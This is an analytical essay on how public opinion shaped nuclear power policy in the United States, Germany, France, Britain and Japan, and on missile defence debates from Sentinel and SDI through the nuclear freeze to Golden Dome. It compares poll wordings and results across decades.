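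In *The United States and the Origins of the Cold War* (1972), John Lewis Gaddis argued that Congress and public opinion left American leaders little room for concessions. Barton Bernstein concluded in 1974 that neither government would take the risks that the other required. Both arguments can be right. A treaty needed the approval of two-thirds of the Senate, which would almost certainly have rejected one that required the United States to give up its bombs early. But the Senate's opposition would have changed the outcome only if Truman had wanted to concede more than it would allow and Stalin would have accepted those terms, and there is little evidence of either.

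Opinion probably did more to prevent the use of force. Between 1945 and 1949, several American generals and writers wanted to attack the Soviet Union, or threaten to, before it had a bomb. But voters were tired of war, and in February 1950 *Newsweek* wrote that preventive war had until then been an "almost forbidden subject" in Congress. There were also military obstacles, since the United States had only 13 atomic bombs at the end of 1947 and did not know where many Soviet plants were, and the Soviet army could have responded by overrunning much of Europe. Such a war would also have required soldiers, whose families had been demanding that they come home faster in the winter after Japan's surrender.

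## How nuclear power lost public support and partly regained it

In December 1953, President Eisenhower proposed that an international agency hold a shared stock of nuclear material for peaceful use. Holl, Anders and Buck (1986), in *United States Civilian Nuclear Power Policy, 1954-1984*, trace American nuclear power policy to this "Atoms for Peace" speech. A 1954 law let private companies own reactors, and the government paid for much of the research. The government also owned the reactor at the first full-scale plant, at Shippingport in Pennsylvania. Twenty years later American utilities were ordering dozens of reactors a year, but they had stopped placing orders by the end of 1978.

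### Seven decades of American polls

Early polls asked about atomic energy in general. HuffPost's *Energy Solution or Accident Waiting to Happen* reports a 1957 survey in which 20% thought nuclear power was almost sure to bring great benefits, 56% thought it could help if people learned to use it wisely, and only 14% doubted that anyone would. In 1964, 45% expected atomic energy to benefit mankind and 28% expected it to be a curse. Few respondents had ever seen a reactor, and those who worried about atomic energy were mostly thinking of war.

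By the mid-1970s pollsters were asking about building more plants. In 1994 Gallup began a different series, on the *use* of nuclear energy "as one of the ways to provide electricity". Gallup says it ran the first poll in the series jointly with the U.S. Council for Energy Awareness, an industry group. Gallup's *Nuclear Energy Support Near Record High in U.S.* (2025) covers the series up to March 2025, and Common Dreams (2016) gives the figures for the series' lowest point. In 2026 Gallup asked a different question, whether the country should put more emphasis on nuclear power (*Less Support in U.S. for Solar, Wind Energy; More for Nuclear*, 2026).

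The table lists the questions separately. It also draws on Rosa's *Public Acceptance of Nuclear Power*, Pew Research Center's *Support for expanding nuclear power is up in both parties since 2020* (2025), and *Resources*, the magazine of an American environmental research institute.

| Question | Results | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Build more nuclear plants? | 1976: 48% for, 31% against | HuffPost |
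| | 1986, after Chernobyl: 62% against | HuffPost |
| | 1999: 26% for, 60% against | Rosa |
| More nuclear plants to generate electricity? | 2020: 43% for; 2025: 59% for | Pew Research Center |
| Use nuclear energy as one of the ways to provide electricity? | 1994: 57% for, 37% against; 2010: 62% for; 2025: 61% for, 35% against | Gallup |
| | 2016: 44% for, 54% against | Common Dreams |
| More or less emphasis on nuclear power? | 2021: 39% more, 28% less; 2026: 46% more, 25% less | Gallup (2026) |
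| A nuclear plant in your community or area? | 1978: 35% for, 56% against | Resources |
| | 2001: 34% for, 63% against; 2026: 45% for, 53% against | Gallup |

Gallup measured support for nuclear power at 61% in 2025 and 46% in 2026, but the difference doesn't show that support collapsed. The 2026 question let people answer "the same emphasis as now", and 26% did. The 46% was the highest result in that question's series.

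Accounts of American opinion in the 1990s seem to conflict because they rely on different survey questions. Rosa, a sociologist, used a question about building new plants and wrote that the opposition which hardened after Chernobyl had remained virtually unchanged. HuffPost used a question about nuclear energy use and describes strong majorities in favour by the early 1990s. Many Americans evidently accepted the existing reactors but did not want more. In 1999, when 60% opposed building new plants, an Associated Press poll reported in the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Is Increasingly Ambivalent Toward Nuclear Power, Poll Says* still found 45% in favour of using nuclear energy.

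Results can also differ when pollsters ask nearly the same question. The American Nuclear Society's *Recent surveys confirm high levels of U.S. nuclear support* (2025) reports that the polling company Bisconti Research asked Gallup's question almost word for word about three months after Gallup did, and found 72% in favour instead of 61%. The 11-point gap is more likely to come from how the two pollsters found their respondents and what else they asked than from a change in opinion over one spring.

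### How critics broke into a closed circle

The political scientists Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones used nuclear power as a main case in *Agendas and Instability in American Politics* (1993). Their explanation starts with the *policy image*, the mix of facts and feelings about a policy that prevails in public debate at a given time. In the 1950s nuclear power had a very good image as a source of cheap, modern electricity from a science that had won the war.

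While that image lasted, a small group could make decisions about nuclear power undisturbed. The Atomic Energy Commission both promoted reactors and licensed them. A single Joint Committee, whose members mostly wanted faster progress, oversaw the commission for both chambers of Congress. The rest of the group consisted of reactor manufacturers and electric utilities. Other politicians had little to gain from interfering with something so popular and technical.

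Then engineers and scientists inside the circle began to disagree about safety, and critics took the disagreements to other *venues*, meaning institutions with the authority to decide. According to IEEE Spectrum, environmentalists in the 1960s were mainly concerned about warm water from power stations harming streams. Local opponents of the Calvert Cliffs plant in Maryland took this concern to court, and in July 1971 the judges ruled that the commission had to consider every kind of environmental damage before granting a licence. Holl and colleagues call the ruling a major cause of a large licensing backlog and higher licensing costs.

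Also in 1971, the commission learned from experiments that the emergency systems for cooling an overheating reactor might not work as designed. It issued new rules, which critics challenged in hearings that lasted a year and a half and that reporters covered. In Kansas, residents, state officials and a local congressman fought a plan to bury radioactive waste in a salt mine. The commission gave up the plan, which also had technical problems.

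In the last step of the explanation, nuclear power's public image and the institutions that oversee it change together. A hearing or lawsuit produces bad news, which gives other politicians a reason to get involved and hold more hearings. Congress abolished the Atomic Energy Commission in 1974, separating the regulators from the promoters, and abolished the Joint Committee three years later. After that, the nuclear industry had to answer to many committees, as well as to state regulators and courts.

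Baumgartner and Jones supported this account by classifying magazine articles on nuclear power by the tone of their titles. Favourable titles dominated until the mid-1960s, but critical ones outnumbered them by about the end of the decade. Titles are a crude measure, but polls still showed large majorities for new plants years later, so the wider public was among the last to turn against nuclear power. Alvin Weinberg, a leading reactor scientist, called public acceptance "the most serious question now facing nuclear energy" when supporters outnumbered opponents by three to one in the Harris poll, according to Resources. He was probably responding to the hearings and lawsuits rather than the polls.

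Rising costs in the same years weaken this account, because a utility that complained about regulators might have been in trouble anyway. The account explains how outsiders gained power over nuclear decisions better than it explains how much they changed the outcome.

### Competing ways to describe a reactor

William Gamson and Andre Modigliani (1989) studied how television news, news magazines, cartoons and opinion columns covered nuclear power over four decades. They found several competing frames, which they called packages. "Progress" presented nuclear power as the next stage of economic development, and after the 1973 oil embargo "energy independence" presented it as a way to stop depending on Arab oil. Among the critical packages, "public accountability" accused companies of putting profit before safety, and "not cost effective" treated reactors as a bad investment. "Runaway" was fatalistic,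 and presented nuclear power as something people had created but could no longer control.

The Enrico Fermi reactor near Detroit partly melted down in October 1966, and the press paid little attention. Gamson and Modigliani took this as a sign that the progress package was then so dominant that journalists had no other way to interpret the accident. By the time a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down in March 1979, critics had spent a decade offering other interpretations of nuclear power, and the accident was national news for weeks.

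They did not claim that coverage caused opinion. People also draw on their own experience and on what friends say, and journalists adjust to what they think their audience believes. But polls from 1979 show how much framing could matter. *Resources* compared twelve questions that linked new plants with a statement about safety, and found that opposition varied by 40 percentage points depending on how much reassurance the question contained. Between 67% and 75% approved of a temporary halt until the safety questions were answered. Only 21% to 26% objected to more licences if the government insisted on better safety standards.

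### What three accidents did to opinion

According to Resources, the Harris poll asked Americans in the same words before and after the Three Mile Island accident whether they were for or against building more nuclear plants. Supporters led by 26 points before the accident and by one point shortly after it. Their lead recovered to 19 points by August but disappeared again in the autumn, when a presidential commission published its report on the accident. In January 1980 supporters led by 12 points, and opposition was seven points higher than before the accident.

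Other measures hardly changed. The share calling nuclear plants "not so safe" rose by only two points between October 1978 and the week after the accident, and opposition to a local plant did not change. One reason is that people interpreted the accident according to what they already believed. Supporters pointed out that nobody had been hurt, while opponents thought luck had prevented a disaster. *Nuclear Power and the Public* (Rankin, Melber and colleagues, 1981), a review of about 230 surveys, found that opposition to local plants had also been growing for years before the accident.

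The national averages hide a difference between men and women. Rankin and colleagues found that women's attitudes changed far more than men's after Three Mile Island, and that two years later only men's attitudes had almost returned to where they started. The gap has lasted. In Pew's 2025 survey, 74% of men and 44% of women favoured more nuclear plants.

The April 1986 explosion at Chernobyl, in Soviet Ukraine, killed about 30 workers and firefighters within a few months and spread fallout across Europe. Afterwards, 62% of Americans opposed building more nuclear plants. Opposition had already been growing in the early 1980s, so the accident accounts for only part of that figure, but a majority still opposed new plants in 1999.

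Americans reacted much less to the meltdowns at Fukushima in Japan in March 2011, even though this was the worst nuclear accident since Chernobyl. In Gallup's annual poll, 57% favoured the use of nuclear energy both just before the accident and a year later. The Civil Society Institute, an American think tank, reported that support had fallen by more than 25%. It compared the 62% who favoured using nuclear energy in Gallup's 2010 poll with the 46% who supported building more reactors in its own poll soon after the accident. Much of that fall could come from the difference between the two questions.

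Asking people whether an accident changed their minds is also an unreliable way to measure lost support. After Three Mile Island, 42% said the accident had made them less inclined to support nuclear power, and after Fukushima 38% said they were less likely to support new plants as a result. Someone who had always opposed reactors could truthfully give either answer.

A panel survey avoids this problem. Vivianne Visschers and Michael Siegrist (2013) questioned nearly 800 people in Switzerland five months before Fukushima and again directly afterwards. They became less willing to accept nuclear power, saw fewer benefits in it and trusted its operators less, but those who had been most trusting before the accident tended to remain so. The researchers surveyed them again about half a year after the accident and judged the overall effect on acceptance to be moderate. Switzerland's government nevertheless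 decided within three months of the accident not to replace its reactors.

### Why Germany closed its reactors and France did not

In the weeks after Fukushima, the polling network WIN-Gallup International asked people in 47 countries what they thought of nuclear energy and what they had thought of it before the accident.

| Country | In favour before, as recalled | In favour after |
|---|---|---|
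| Japan | 62% | 39% |
| France | 66% | 58% |
| Germany | 34% | 26% |

People don't reliably remember their own past opinions, so the size of each fall is uncertain. Still, support seems to have dropped by about as much in France as in Germany, so the shock alone can't explain why the two governments did opposite things. The biggest difference was the situation each government was in when the shock came.

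Most Germans opposed nuclear power before the Fukushima accident, and they could vote for the Greens, a party that grew partly out of protests against reactors in the 1970s. Germany's proportional voting system gave the Greens seats in parliament from 1983. In government with the Social Democrats, they passed a law in 2002 to phase out nuclear power. In the autumn of 2010, Chancellor Angela Merkel's coalition kept the phase-out but extended the reactors' lives. The decision was unpopular, and the tsunami hit Fukushima only a few months later.

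Merkel suspended the extension three days later and ordered the oldest reactors shut down. Her party faced an election in Baden-Württemberg, a rich state it had governed since 1953. It lost anyway, and the Greens led a German state government for the first time. In June parliament voted by 513 to 79 to close every reactor by 2022. The plan was also feasible, since nuclear power provided less than a quarter of Germany's electricity and an earlier law had already provided for a phase-out.

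French reactors provided about three-quarters of the country's electricity. The state owned most of the company that ran them, governments of both main parties had built them, and no other source could replace them within ten years. The Socialists promised the French Greens in 2011 to cut the nuclear share to half and made this law in 2015, but later governments delayed the target and then dropped it.

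In Britain, Labour and the Conservatives had both come to support new reactors before the 2011 Fukushima accident, and the voting system left the Greens with one seat. Voters who disliked the policy had no large party offering an alternative. According to Wouter Poortinga and colleagues (2013), British attitudes barely changed after the accident, while confidence in nuclear power collapsed in Japan.

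In Japan, public opinion and policy moved together at first. By May 2012 all the country's reactors were offline, and in practice operators needed the agreement of local leaders before restarting them. Public support took more than a decade to recover, reaching a majority only in early 2023, when 51% told the newspaper *Asahi Shimbun* that they favoured restarts.

Germany's last three reactors closed in April 2023, a few months later than planned because of the energy crisis that followed Russia's invasion of Ukraine. The government went ahead even though 59% of Germans polled by Infratest dimap that month said the exit was wrong. The shift in opinion looks like a thermostatic response, in which people want more nuclear power as the state supplies less, but high energy prices are at least as good an explanation.

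### Did the public kill nuclear power in America?

In *Nuclear Power The Decision Makers Speak*, Cohen and Lichter argue that activist groups, worried citizens and above all the mass media took nuclear decisions away from professionals. *Turning the tide of public opinion on nuclear power*, an industry history, describes a sudden turn against nuclear power in the mid-1970s and links it to a young generation of environmentalists. If they are right, public fear can cause a large programme to fail even when the technology is sound.

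The timing does not fit, because reactor orders collapsed before nuclear power lost majority support. By that history's own figures, utilities ordered close to 40 reactors a year in 1973 and 1974, only about a dozen over the next four years, and none after 1978. In October 1978, supporters of new plants still outnumbered opponents by two to one.

Slower growth in electricity demand is a better explanation for the dropped reactor plans. Demand had grown by about 7% a year for decades, so utilities ordered plants expecting it to double every ten years. After the oil embargo began in October 1973, prices rose and demand hardly grew in 1974. It then grew at less than half the old rate. No reactor ordered between 1974 and 1978 was ever finished. Utilities that no longer needed the power also dropped plans for coal-fired plants, which fear of radiation cannot explain.

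Utilities had also bought designs that nobody had tested at full size. Holl and colleagues note that by 1967 they were ordering reactors of 800 to 1,100 megawatts, when the largest in operation produced 255. Builders had to solve the problems on site. The government later calculated that American plants begun between 1966 and 1977 cost on average about three times the original estimate to build, before interest.

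Every delay added to the interest bill, because a reactor earns nothing until it is finished. A utility that borrowed $1 billion at the start and repaid it, with interest, when the plant opened would owe about $1.28 billion after five years at 5%, but about $3.9 billion after twelve years at 12%. Interest rates rose steeply during the 1970s, and at the start of the 1980s banks' standard rate for their best customers passed 20%.

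This arithmetic is also the best argument for the other side. Lawsuits and hearings caused some of the delays, and an extra year at 12% interest adds about an eighth to the debt. Bet On It's *What Americans Think About Nuclear Power* argues that regulation is responsible for most of the construction time and cost, and notes that the cost per kilowatt has risen five- to tenfold since the 1970s. On this view, a small number of opponents and a cautious regulator were enough to delay plants and raise their cost, even without a hostile public.

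Regulation clearly raised the cost of nuclear plants, but the claim that it caused most of the increase is hard to defend. Some of the new rules dealt with real defects, such as cooling systems whose reliability was in doubt. Philip Eash-Gates and colleagues (2020) found that most of the increase in American construction costs between 1976 and 1987 came from indirect expenses such as engineering and supervision. Safety rules added to these expenses, but so did low productivity and poor planning. Costs also rose, though less steeply, in France, where protesters had few ways to delay a plant.

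American voters usually rejected ballot measures against nuclear power. Seven states voted down restrictions in 1976. In 1980, a year after Three Mile Island, Maine voters refused to close their state's plant, and voters in Missouri and South Dakota rejected restrictions. Oregon was the exception, banning new plants until the federal government had somewhere to put the waste and requiring a public vote on each new plant after that.

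Opposition did close some plants. On Long Island, the Shoreham reactor was almost complete in 1983 when Suffolk County decided that safe evacuation was impossible and refused to take part in emergency planning. The plant cost more than $5 billion and never operated commercially. In 1989 voters in Sacramento shut down Rancho Seco, a working reactor with a poor record. Opponents had the most power where a plant needed local cooperation, as with data centres in 2026.

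The federal government had one large nuclear project in these years, the Clinch River breeder reactor in Tennessee, which would have made more fuel than it used. President Nixon called the breeder the best hope for clean energy in 1971. President Carter tried to stop the project because its plutonium could help other countries make bombs, and the Senate ended it in October 1983, after its estimated cost had multiplied. Public fear did not create the coalition against it, in which fiscal conservatives voted with environmentalists.

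Public opposition was probably not the reason orders for new plants stopped, although organised opponents delayed many plants and made them more expensive. Public hostility mattered more afterwards, because once most people opposed new plants, politicians had little reason to rescue the industry.

### The recovery since 2016

Support for nuclear power fell to its lowest point in Gallup's series in March 2016, five years after Fukushima, so fear of accidents is not an obvious cause. Among Republicans, it dropped from 68% to 53% in one year. Gallup's explanation is that people saw less need for reactors because energy was cheap, and it suggests that inflation after 2021 helped support recover. The role of inflation is doubtful, because the share of Americans who worried a great deal about energy fell from 47% in 2022 to 35% in 2025 while support for nuclear power kept rising.

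Concern about climate change explains some of the recovery. When Pew asked supporters in 2025 for their main reason, 40% said that nuclear power was clean or low in carbon. This argument had much less appeal in 1999, when 55% rejected nuclear power even as a way to deal with the pollution that causes climate change. But concern about the climate is unlikely to explain the change among Republicans, whose support for new plants rose by 16 points between 2020 and 2025, slightly more than Democrats'. Over roughly the same period, the share of Republicans who wanted to give fossil fuels priority over wind and solar doubled to 71%, according to Pew Research Center's *Americans' Shifting Views on Energy Issues* (2026).

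The evidence is mixed on whether support recovered because people forgot the accidents. If it did, Americans too young to remember Chernobyl should be the most supportive. In Gallup's 2026 poll, half of adults under 35 would accept a plant in their area, compared with 39% of those aged 55 and over. But on national policy, 40% of the younger group wanted more emphasis on nuclear power, compared with 44% of the older group. Pew found that Republicans under 30 were 14 points less likely than those over 64 to want more plants. Worry about safety seems to have eased overall, and cost is now a main concern, according to ecoAmerica's *Americans See Nuclear, Wind, and Solar as Key to Affordable Power* (2026), which draws on nine years of surveys.

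Party leaders' positions on nuclear power also changed, which fits the rise in support among both parties' voters better than energy prices or climate concern do. Democratic politicians had kept their distance from nuclear power for decades, but the party's 2020 platform endorsed it as part of climate policy, and in 2022 a Democratic Congress gave existing reactors a tax credit. President Trump kept many of the nuclear tax incentives and signed four executive orders in 2025 to expand the industry. Voters in each party could therefore hear their own leaders support nuclear power for reasons that suited them, and hardly any prominent politician argued against it. Republicans and Democrats are now closer on nuclear power than on any other energy source Pew or Gallup asked about.

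Policy seems to have changed before public opinion did. Congress passed laws in 2018 and 2019 to help new reactor designs, when Gallup's respondents were evenly split at best. Government leaders had also started Atoms for Peace long before anyone outside government asked for a reactor. The order of events doesn't prove that leaders persuaded the public, since both could have been reacting to the same news about the climate, Russia and the electricity needs of AI. In March 2026, less than half the public thought the government should encourage nuclear power, with support at 38% among Democrats and 54% among Republicans.

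Support was last this high in 2010, but little construction followed. Utilities had applied to build more than two dozen reactors, but cheap shale gas and weak demand made most of them unprofitable. Work began on four new ones. Two in Georgia opened years late, in 2023 and 2024. The owners of the two in South Carolina abandoned them in 2017 after spending about $9 billion.

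## Missile defence and the nuclear freeze as rival promises of safety

People could want reactors for their electricity, but missile defence and its main rival in the early 1980s, a freeze on nuclear weapons, offered only safety. On 23 March 1983 President Reagan proposed what became the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI). According to Caldwell's *The President's Strategic Defense Initiative* (1985), its researchers were to find out whether the United States could deploy an effective, non-nuclear defence against ballistic missiles within 20 to 30 years. The freeze campaign wanted both superpowers to stop testing, producing and deploying nuclear weapons. Randall Forsberg, a young defence researcher, started the campaign, according to Wittner's *The Nuclear Freeze and Its Impact*.

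SDI did not need Soviet consent, but it needed a great deal of money and several inventions. Although the freeze needed too little money to be a large programme itself, it would have worked only if the Soviet Union also froze its arsenal and the United States could verify this.

### A defence that many Americans thought they had

In 1986 Thomas Graham and Bernard Kramer reviewed four decades of polls on missile defence for *Public Opinion Quarterly*. Graham's *Public Attitudes Towards Active Defense* (1986) is a fuller collection that gives the wording of 74 national polls. It shows that most Americans believed a defence already existed. In 1964, 66% said the United States had anti-missile missiles ready for action, and in 1968, 70% did, although the country had not deployed any.

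In 1979, 31% of respondents told Harris that the country's defence against a Soviet missile attack was very effective, and another 43% called it somewhat effective. Some of them may have counted the threat to retaliate as a defence, but the questions from the 1960s cannot be read that way.

People who think they are protected have little reason to demand protection, but they can be easy to alarm. In August 1982 the polling company Sindlinger asked people whether they were aware that the country had no means of stopping incoming missiles, and 66% were not. Having just given respondents a reason to want a defence, it then asked whether they would favour deploying one if the country could build it, and 86% said yes.

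### Interceptors near the suburbs

In September 1967 Secretary of Defense Robert McNamara announced Sentinel, a "thin" defence against the few missiles that China was expected to have soon. Its interceptors would carry nuclear warheads. Two months later the army named the first ten areas it would survey for bases, and eight were near large cities. *Stopping Sentinel*, a chapter from a 1974 book that sympathises with the scientists who opposed the system, points out that the main interceptor had a range of about 400 miles, so it did not need to be near a city. Urban bases made sense mainly as the start of a much larger defence against the Soviet Union.

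What followed was hard to predict from earlier polls. In 1964 the National Opinion Research Center asked people to rate the desirability of anti-missile missiles from minus three to plus three. The top score was given by 61% for missiles around all larger American cities and by 46% for missiles around their own or the nearest city. The share fell to 29% if the missiles might go off by accident. Support was weaker close to home, but few people were opposed. As late as June 1968, 49% said they would rather live in a defended area and 23% in an undefended one.

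People who learned that the army wanted a site in their own suburb reacted differently. In November 1968 physicists at Argonne National Laboratory, near Chicago, told local journalists where the bases might go. Nearly 400 people came to a meeting in the suburb of Westchester, where the army was considering the town dump, and all but about 25 raised their hands against the base. "We'd rather have the dump," said a woman collecting signatures. In Seattle, the Audubon Society and the Junior Chamber of Commerce joined the same coalition. More than 2,000 people attended an army briefing in Reading, Massachusetts.

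The residents feared an accidental nuclear explosion and lower property prices. Most of the scientists worried far more about the arms race. They considered an accident possible but unlikely, and emphasised the risk because it made people listen.

People who attend protest meetings don't represent the country, but their opposition did reach Congress. One Illinois senator was receiving 750 to 1,000 letters a week, nearly all of them hostile to Sentinel. The Pentagon found in its own analysis that newspapers which had supported the system began to oppose it after the Chicago protests started.

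Work on Sentinel stopped in February 1969. On 14 March President Nixon moved the bases to remote areas and renamed the system Safeguard. Its main task was now to protect American missiles in their silos. In his announcement, held in the collections of the Minnesota Historical Society, Nixon explained that the sites had moved away from cities because the system would not defend them. The redesign met the objection of people living near the original sites, but it gave up the defence of cities, which was what most people wanted from a missile defence.

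In July 1969 Gallup found that 72% of the public had not heard of Nixon's Safeguard plan or had no opinion on it, while 18% were in favour and 10% against. Harris had described the plan to its respondents in April and found 48% in favour and 25% against, so many of them probably formed their opinions on the spot. Graham found that the best-educated respondents had turned against the system by July, apparently because scientists had persuaded them that it would not work. In August the Senate let Safeguard go ahead only because Vice President Spiro Agnew broke a tie.

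The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972 limited each superpower to two sites. Nixon's Secretary of Defense, Melvin Laird, told Congress he had accepted the limit because he no longer expected legislators to fund a national system. The US Army finished one site, in North Dakota, and closed it in 1976.

### How the wording changed support for SDI

Three polls taken in the same week of April 1983 found 36%, 54% and 67% in favour of Reagan's proposal. The table gives these and some later results, all from Graham's collection.

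| Date and pollster | What the question described | For | Against |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 1983, Harris | "Spending billions of dollars" on laser and particle beams in space | 36% | 58% |
| April 1983, ABC/Washington Post | "Defensive weapons" that use lasers and particle beams | 54% | 37% |
| April 1983, CBS/New York Times | Trying to develop a system that some call difficult and others call impractical and expensive | 67% | 25% |
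| April 1984, Penn & Schoen | Weapons in space that would protect the country by destroying "any incoming missiles" | 75% | 17% |
| July 1985, ABC/Washington Post | Space weapons, with a guarantee of protection as the case for them, and failure, an arms race and a cost of many billions as the case against | 41% | 53% |
| September 1985, Marttila & Kiley | Developing "Star Wars" instead of keeping the ABM Treaty | 37% | 48% |
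| November 1985, CBS/New York Times | Developing "Star Wars" instead of negotiating a cut in nuclear missiles | 33% | 53% |

The CBS question also mentioned expense, yet it drew almost twice as much support as Harris's. It asked only whether the country should try, and people can favour trying without agreeing to spend billions.

A September 1984 poll by the research company Abt provides better evidence on cost and feasibility. Abt asked the same thousand people about several versions of a defence against nuclear missiles and bombers. Such a defence had 80% support, which fell to 58% if it raised military spending by at least a tenth. Support was 57% if the defence let through a tenth of the missiles and bombers, and 44% if it also used nuclear explosives.

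Marttila & Kiley, a Boston polling firm, found an even steeper fall a year later. Among registered voters, 86% supported a perfect defence, 44% supported a system that protected missile sites and some population centres without guaranteeing the safety of many major cities, and 21% supported one that protected only missiles, key bases and Washington. Sindlinger had asked a similar question that May for the Committee on the Present Danger, which campaigned for stronger American forces, and reported 61% support for defending only the country's retaliatory missiles. The 40-point gap between such similar proposals may partly reflect who paid for the polls.

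In a Los Angeles Times poll of November 1985, only 10% thought SDI would become a "leakproof umbrella", 32% thought it would reduce the number of missiles getting through, and 22% thought it would never be effective. Yet 58% wanted to develop it. In the same poll, 59% said that the $26 billion Reagan wanted for five years of research was too much, and 61% favoured an agreement to outlaw all military weapons in space. At least 19% must therefore have wanted both to develop SDI and to have a ban that would have covered any weapons it put in orbit.

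People's answers on arms control depended on whether they had to accept a particular bargain. In November 1985, 71% told ABC and the Washington Post that an agreement to reduce nuclear arms was more important than space weapons, and 21% said the reverse. But when the pollsters said that Reagan considered the weapons essential, and asked people to suppose that stopping them was the only way to get an agreement, 52% opposed stopping and 41% supported it. Reagan's opinion was an elite cue, which may explain why this result differs from that month's CBS poll, in which 53% chose negotiation.

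A 1985 document in the Reagan Library (2024) blamed journalists for continuing to use the name "Star Wars" and cited surveys in which the name increased opposition. But the name can't have mattered very much, because another pollster called the system "so-called Star Wars" twice that year and found clear pluralities or majorities for it both times. As with "killer robots", the mocking name affected opinion less than the arguments and prices that came with it.

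Opinion also changed between polls that used the same wording. In the ABC/Washington Post series, approval of Reagan's missile defence plan rose from 41% in July 1985 to 55% in November, just before he met the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, in Geneva. Reagan was in the news defending the plan, and many people seem to have adopted his view.

### What the freeze campaign won

The freeze was at least as popular as SDI, and most people saw no need to choose between them. In May 1983 Gallup told respondents that a freeze would stop both countries from developing defences, and 63% said they would still favour it while 23% said they would now oppose it. A year later, 54% in the Penn & Schoen poll wanted work on defensive space weapons to continue even if the two countries negotiated a freeze.

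The freeze campaign had shown its strength in 1982. Its rally in New York's Central Park on 12 June drew an estimated 750,000 to one million people. That autumn about 18 million Americans voted on freeze proposals and 60% approved, according to Nuclear Watch New Mexico. The Christian Science Monitor's *A strong vote for nuclear freeze* reports that, of the nine states that voted in November, only Arizona appeared to be rejecting the freeze, while it was narrowly ahead in California.

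The freeze ballot measures were not binding. New Jersey's ballot question, reproduced in Macmillan's *The Nuclear Freeze Movement*, asked voters whether they supported a "mutual" freeze, so they did not have to decide what the United States should do if the Soviet Union refused.

The House rejected an immediate freeze by two votes in August 1982 and passed a freeze resolution by 278 to 149 the following May. NZPA-Reuter's *Symbolic freeze vote tied to arms cuts* reports that the resolution was non-binding and that Reagan's supporters had amended it so that a freeze would lapse unless arms reductions followed within a set time. The Republican Senate never passed it. Later in May 1983, the House voted to release money for the MX, a large new missile that a freeze would have stopped.

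The freeze campaign's most concrete success had been against the MX missile. In December 1982 Congress refused to fund the missile's immediate production. Cockburn and Ridgeway (1983), in *The Freeze Movement Versus Reagan*, credited the movement with this first successful rebellion against a major weapons programme, but acknowledged that Congress had only withheld the money. The MX also had no agreed basing plan, which gave legislators indifferent to the freeze a reason to hesitate.

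### Did the freeze change Reagan, or did he absorb it?

An admiring article on the site Waging Nonviolence (2012) says the freeze movement created the conditions in which Reagan's administration gave up its refusal to negotiate with Moscow. The timing gives this some support. Reagan opened talks on long-range weapons in June 1982, the month of the Central Park rally, and by 1984 he was campaigning for re-election as a man of peace.

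In *Way Out There in the Blue* (2000), the journalist Frances FitzGerald argued that SDI was partly a response to the antinuclear movement. In her account, Reagan was losing the argument over the arms race and offered to make nuclear weapons "impotent and obsolete", a goal that sounded more ambitious than a freeze. He announced SDI a week after the House began to debate the freeze resolution.

If Reagan meant his speech to defeat the freeze resolution, it failed, since the House passed the resolution six weeks later. He also had other reasons to propose missile defences. He had disliked relying on retaliation for years, and in February 1983 his military chiefs, frustrated by the trouble over the MX missile, advised him to look harder at defences. The freeze campaign may therefore have helped to produce SDI in two ways, by frightening the White House and by helping to block the MX.

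In the longer run, SDI gave Reagan an answer on nuclear war that voters liked. The Democrats put the freeze in their 1984 platform. After the second presidential debate that October, 57% of respondents to a Harris poll said Reagan had been more convincing on "Star Wars", while 23% chose his opponent, Walter Mondale. Reagan's lead on the debate as a whole was only ten points. He won 49 states, though mostly for other reasons, such as the economic recovery.

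The freeze movement probably made talks and a softer tone more attractive to Reagan. The case for crediting it with the 1987 treaty that abolished intermediate-range missiles is much weaker, because by then the movement had been shrinking for years. The main change was in Moscow, where Gorbachev, in power since 1985, had made large concessions.

### How missile defence survived

Congress never gave SDI all the money Reagan requested, but it raised the budget from about $1.4 billion in 1985 to more than $3 billion in 1987. Thousands of scientists and engineers, including more than half the professors in the country's leading physics departments, signed a pledge to refuse SDI money. A panel of the American Physical Society concluded in 1987 that it would take at least a decade of research just to learn whether beam weapons could defend against missiles.

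The pledge showed Congress that most academic physicists were unconvinced by missile defence. It had little effect as a boycott because weapons laboratories and companies did most of the work and welcomed the funding.

The Clinton administration ended SDI after ten years and $30 billion, according to Reason's *Trump's 'Golden Dome' Estimated To Cost $1.2 Trillion, New Report Reveals* (2026). But it kept the office that ran the programme, renamed it and told it to concentrate on shorter-range missiles. President George W. Bush withdrew from the ABM Treaty in 2002, and two years later the first of a few dozen interceptors went into silos in Alaska, to stop a small attack from a country such as North Korea.

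The missile defence programme lasted longer than its original promise because officials could give its staff and contractors a more modest task. The freeze campaign relied on volunteers, many of whom left once the superpowers resumed talks.

### Golden Dome

President Trump revived the promise of a shield for the whole country in January 2025, when he ordered the system he later named Golden Dome. He put its cost at $175 billion and expected it to be working by the end of his term. MeriTalk's *CBO Estimates Golden Dome Could Cost $1.2 Trillion Over 20 Years* reports that the Pentagon's estimate has since risen to $185 billion and that completion has slipped to 2035.

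That much larger estimate came from the Congressional Budget Office (CBO) in May 2026. The Pentagon had not published a design, so the CBO priced one of its own. Most of the money would go on 7,800 satellites carrying interceptors, according to The Spokesman-Review's *US budget watchdog estimates Golden Dome will cost $1.2 trillion*. Even this system could stop only an attack by a regional power such as North Korea, and Russia or China could overwhelm it.

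The two figures measure different things. Military Times' *Trump’s Golden Dome missile shield estimated to cost $1.2 trillion* (2026) quotes the CBO's explanation that the Pentagon's number seems to cover a shorter period, and that the Pentagon may be planning a smaller system or expecting money from other budgets. General Michael Guetlein, who runs the programme, stands by the $185 billion estimate and says he will not produce the space interceptors if they prove unaffordable. Without them, Golden Dome would be much closer to the limited defence the country already has.

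Poll results again depend on what people are told about the price. In an autumn 2025 survey of 2,507 American adults, sponsored by the foundation that promotes Reagan's legacy, 68% supported more spending on Golden Dome and 26% opposed it (Breaking Defense, 2025). True North Wire's *Poll shows most Canadians reject joining Trump's "Golden Dome"* (2025) describes a poll in which Canadians were told that joining would cost US$61 billion and were offered stronger Canadian forces instead. Only 17% wanted to pay for the shield, and 63% preferred stronger forces. Canadians were also angry with Trump that year, so the price alone doesn't explain the result.

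No comparable American poll has covered the $1.2 trillion. The nearest is a July 2026 question about raising the whole defence budget from $891 billion to $1.14 trillion. YouGov's *Plus polling on AI, military spending, nuclear energy, and nuclear weapons* reports that 30% favoured the increase and 55% opposed it.

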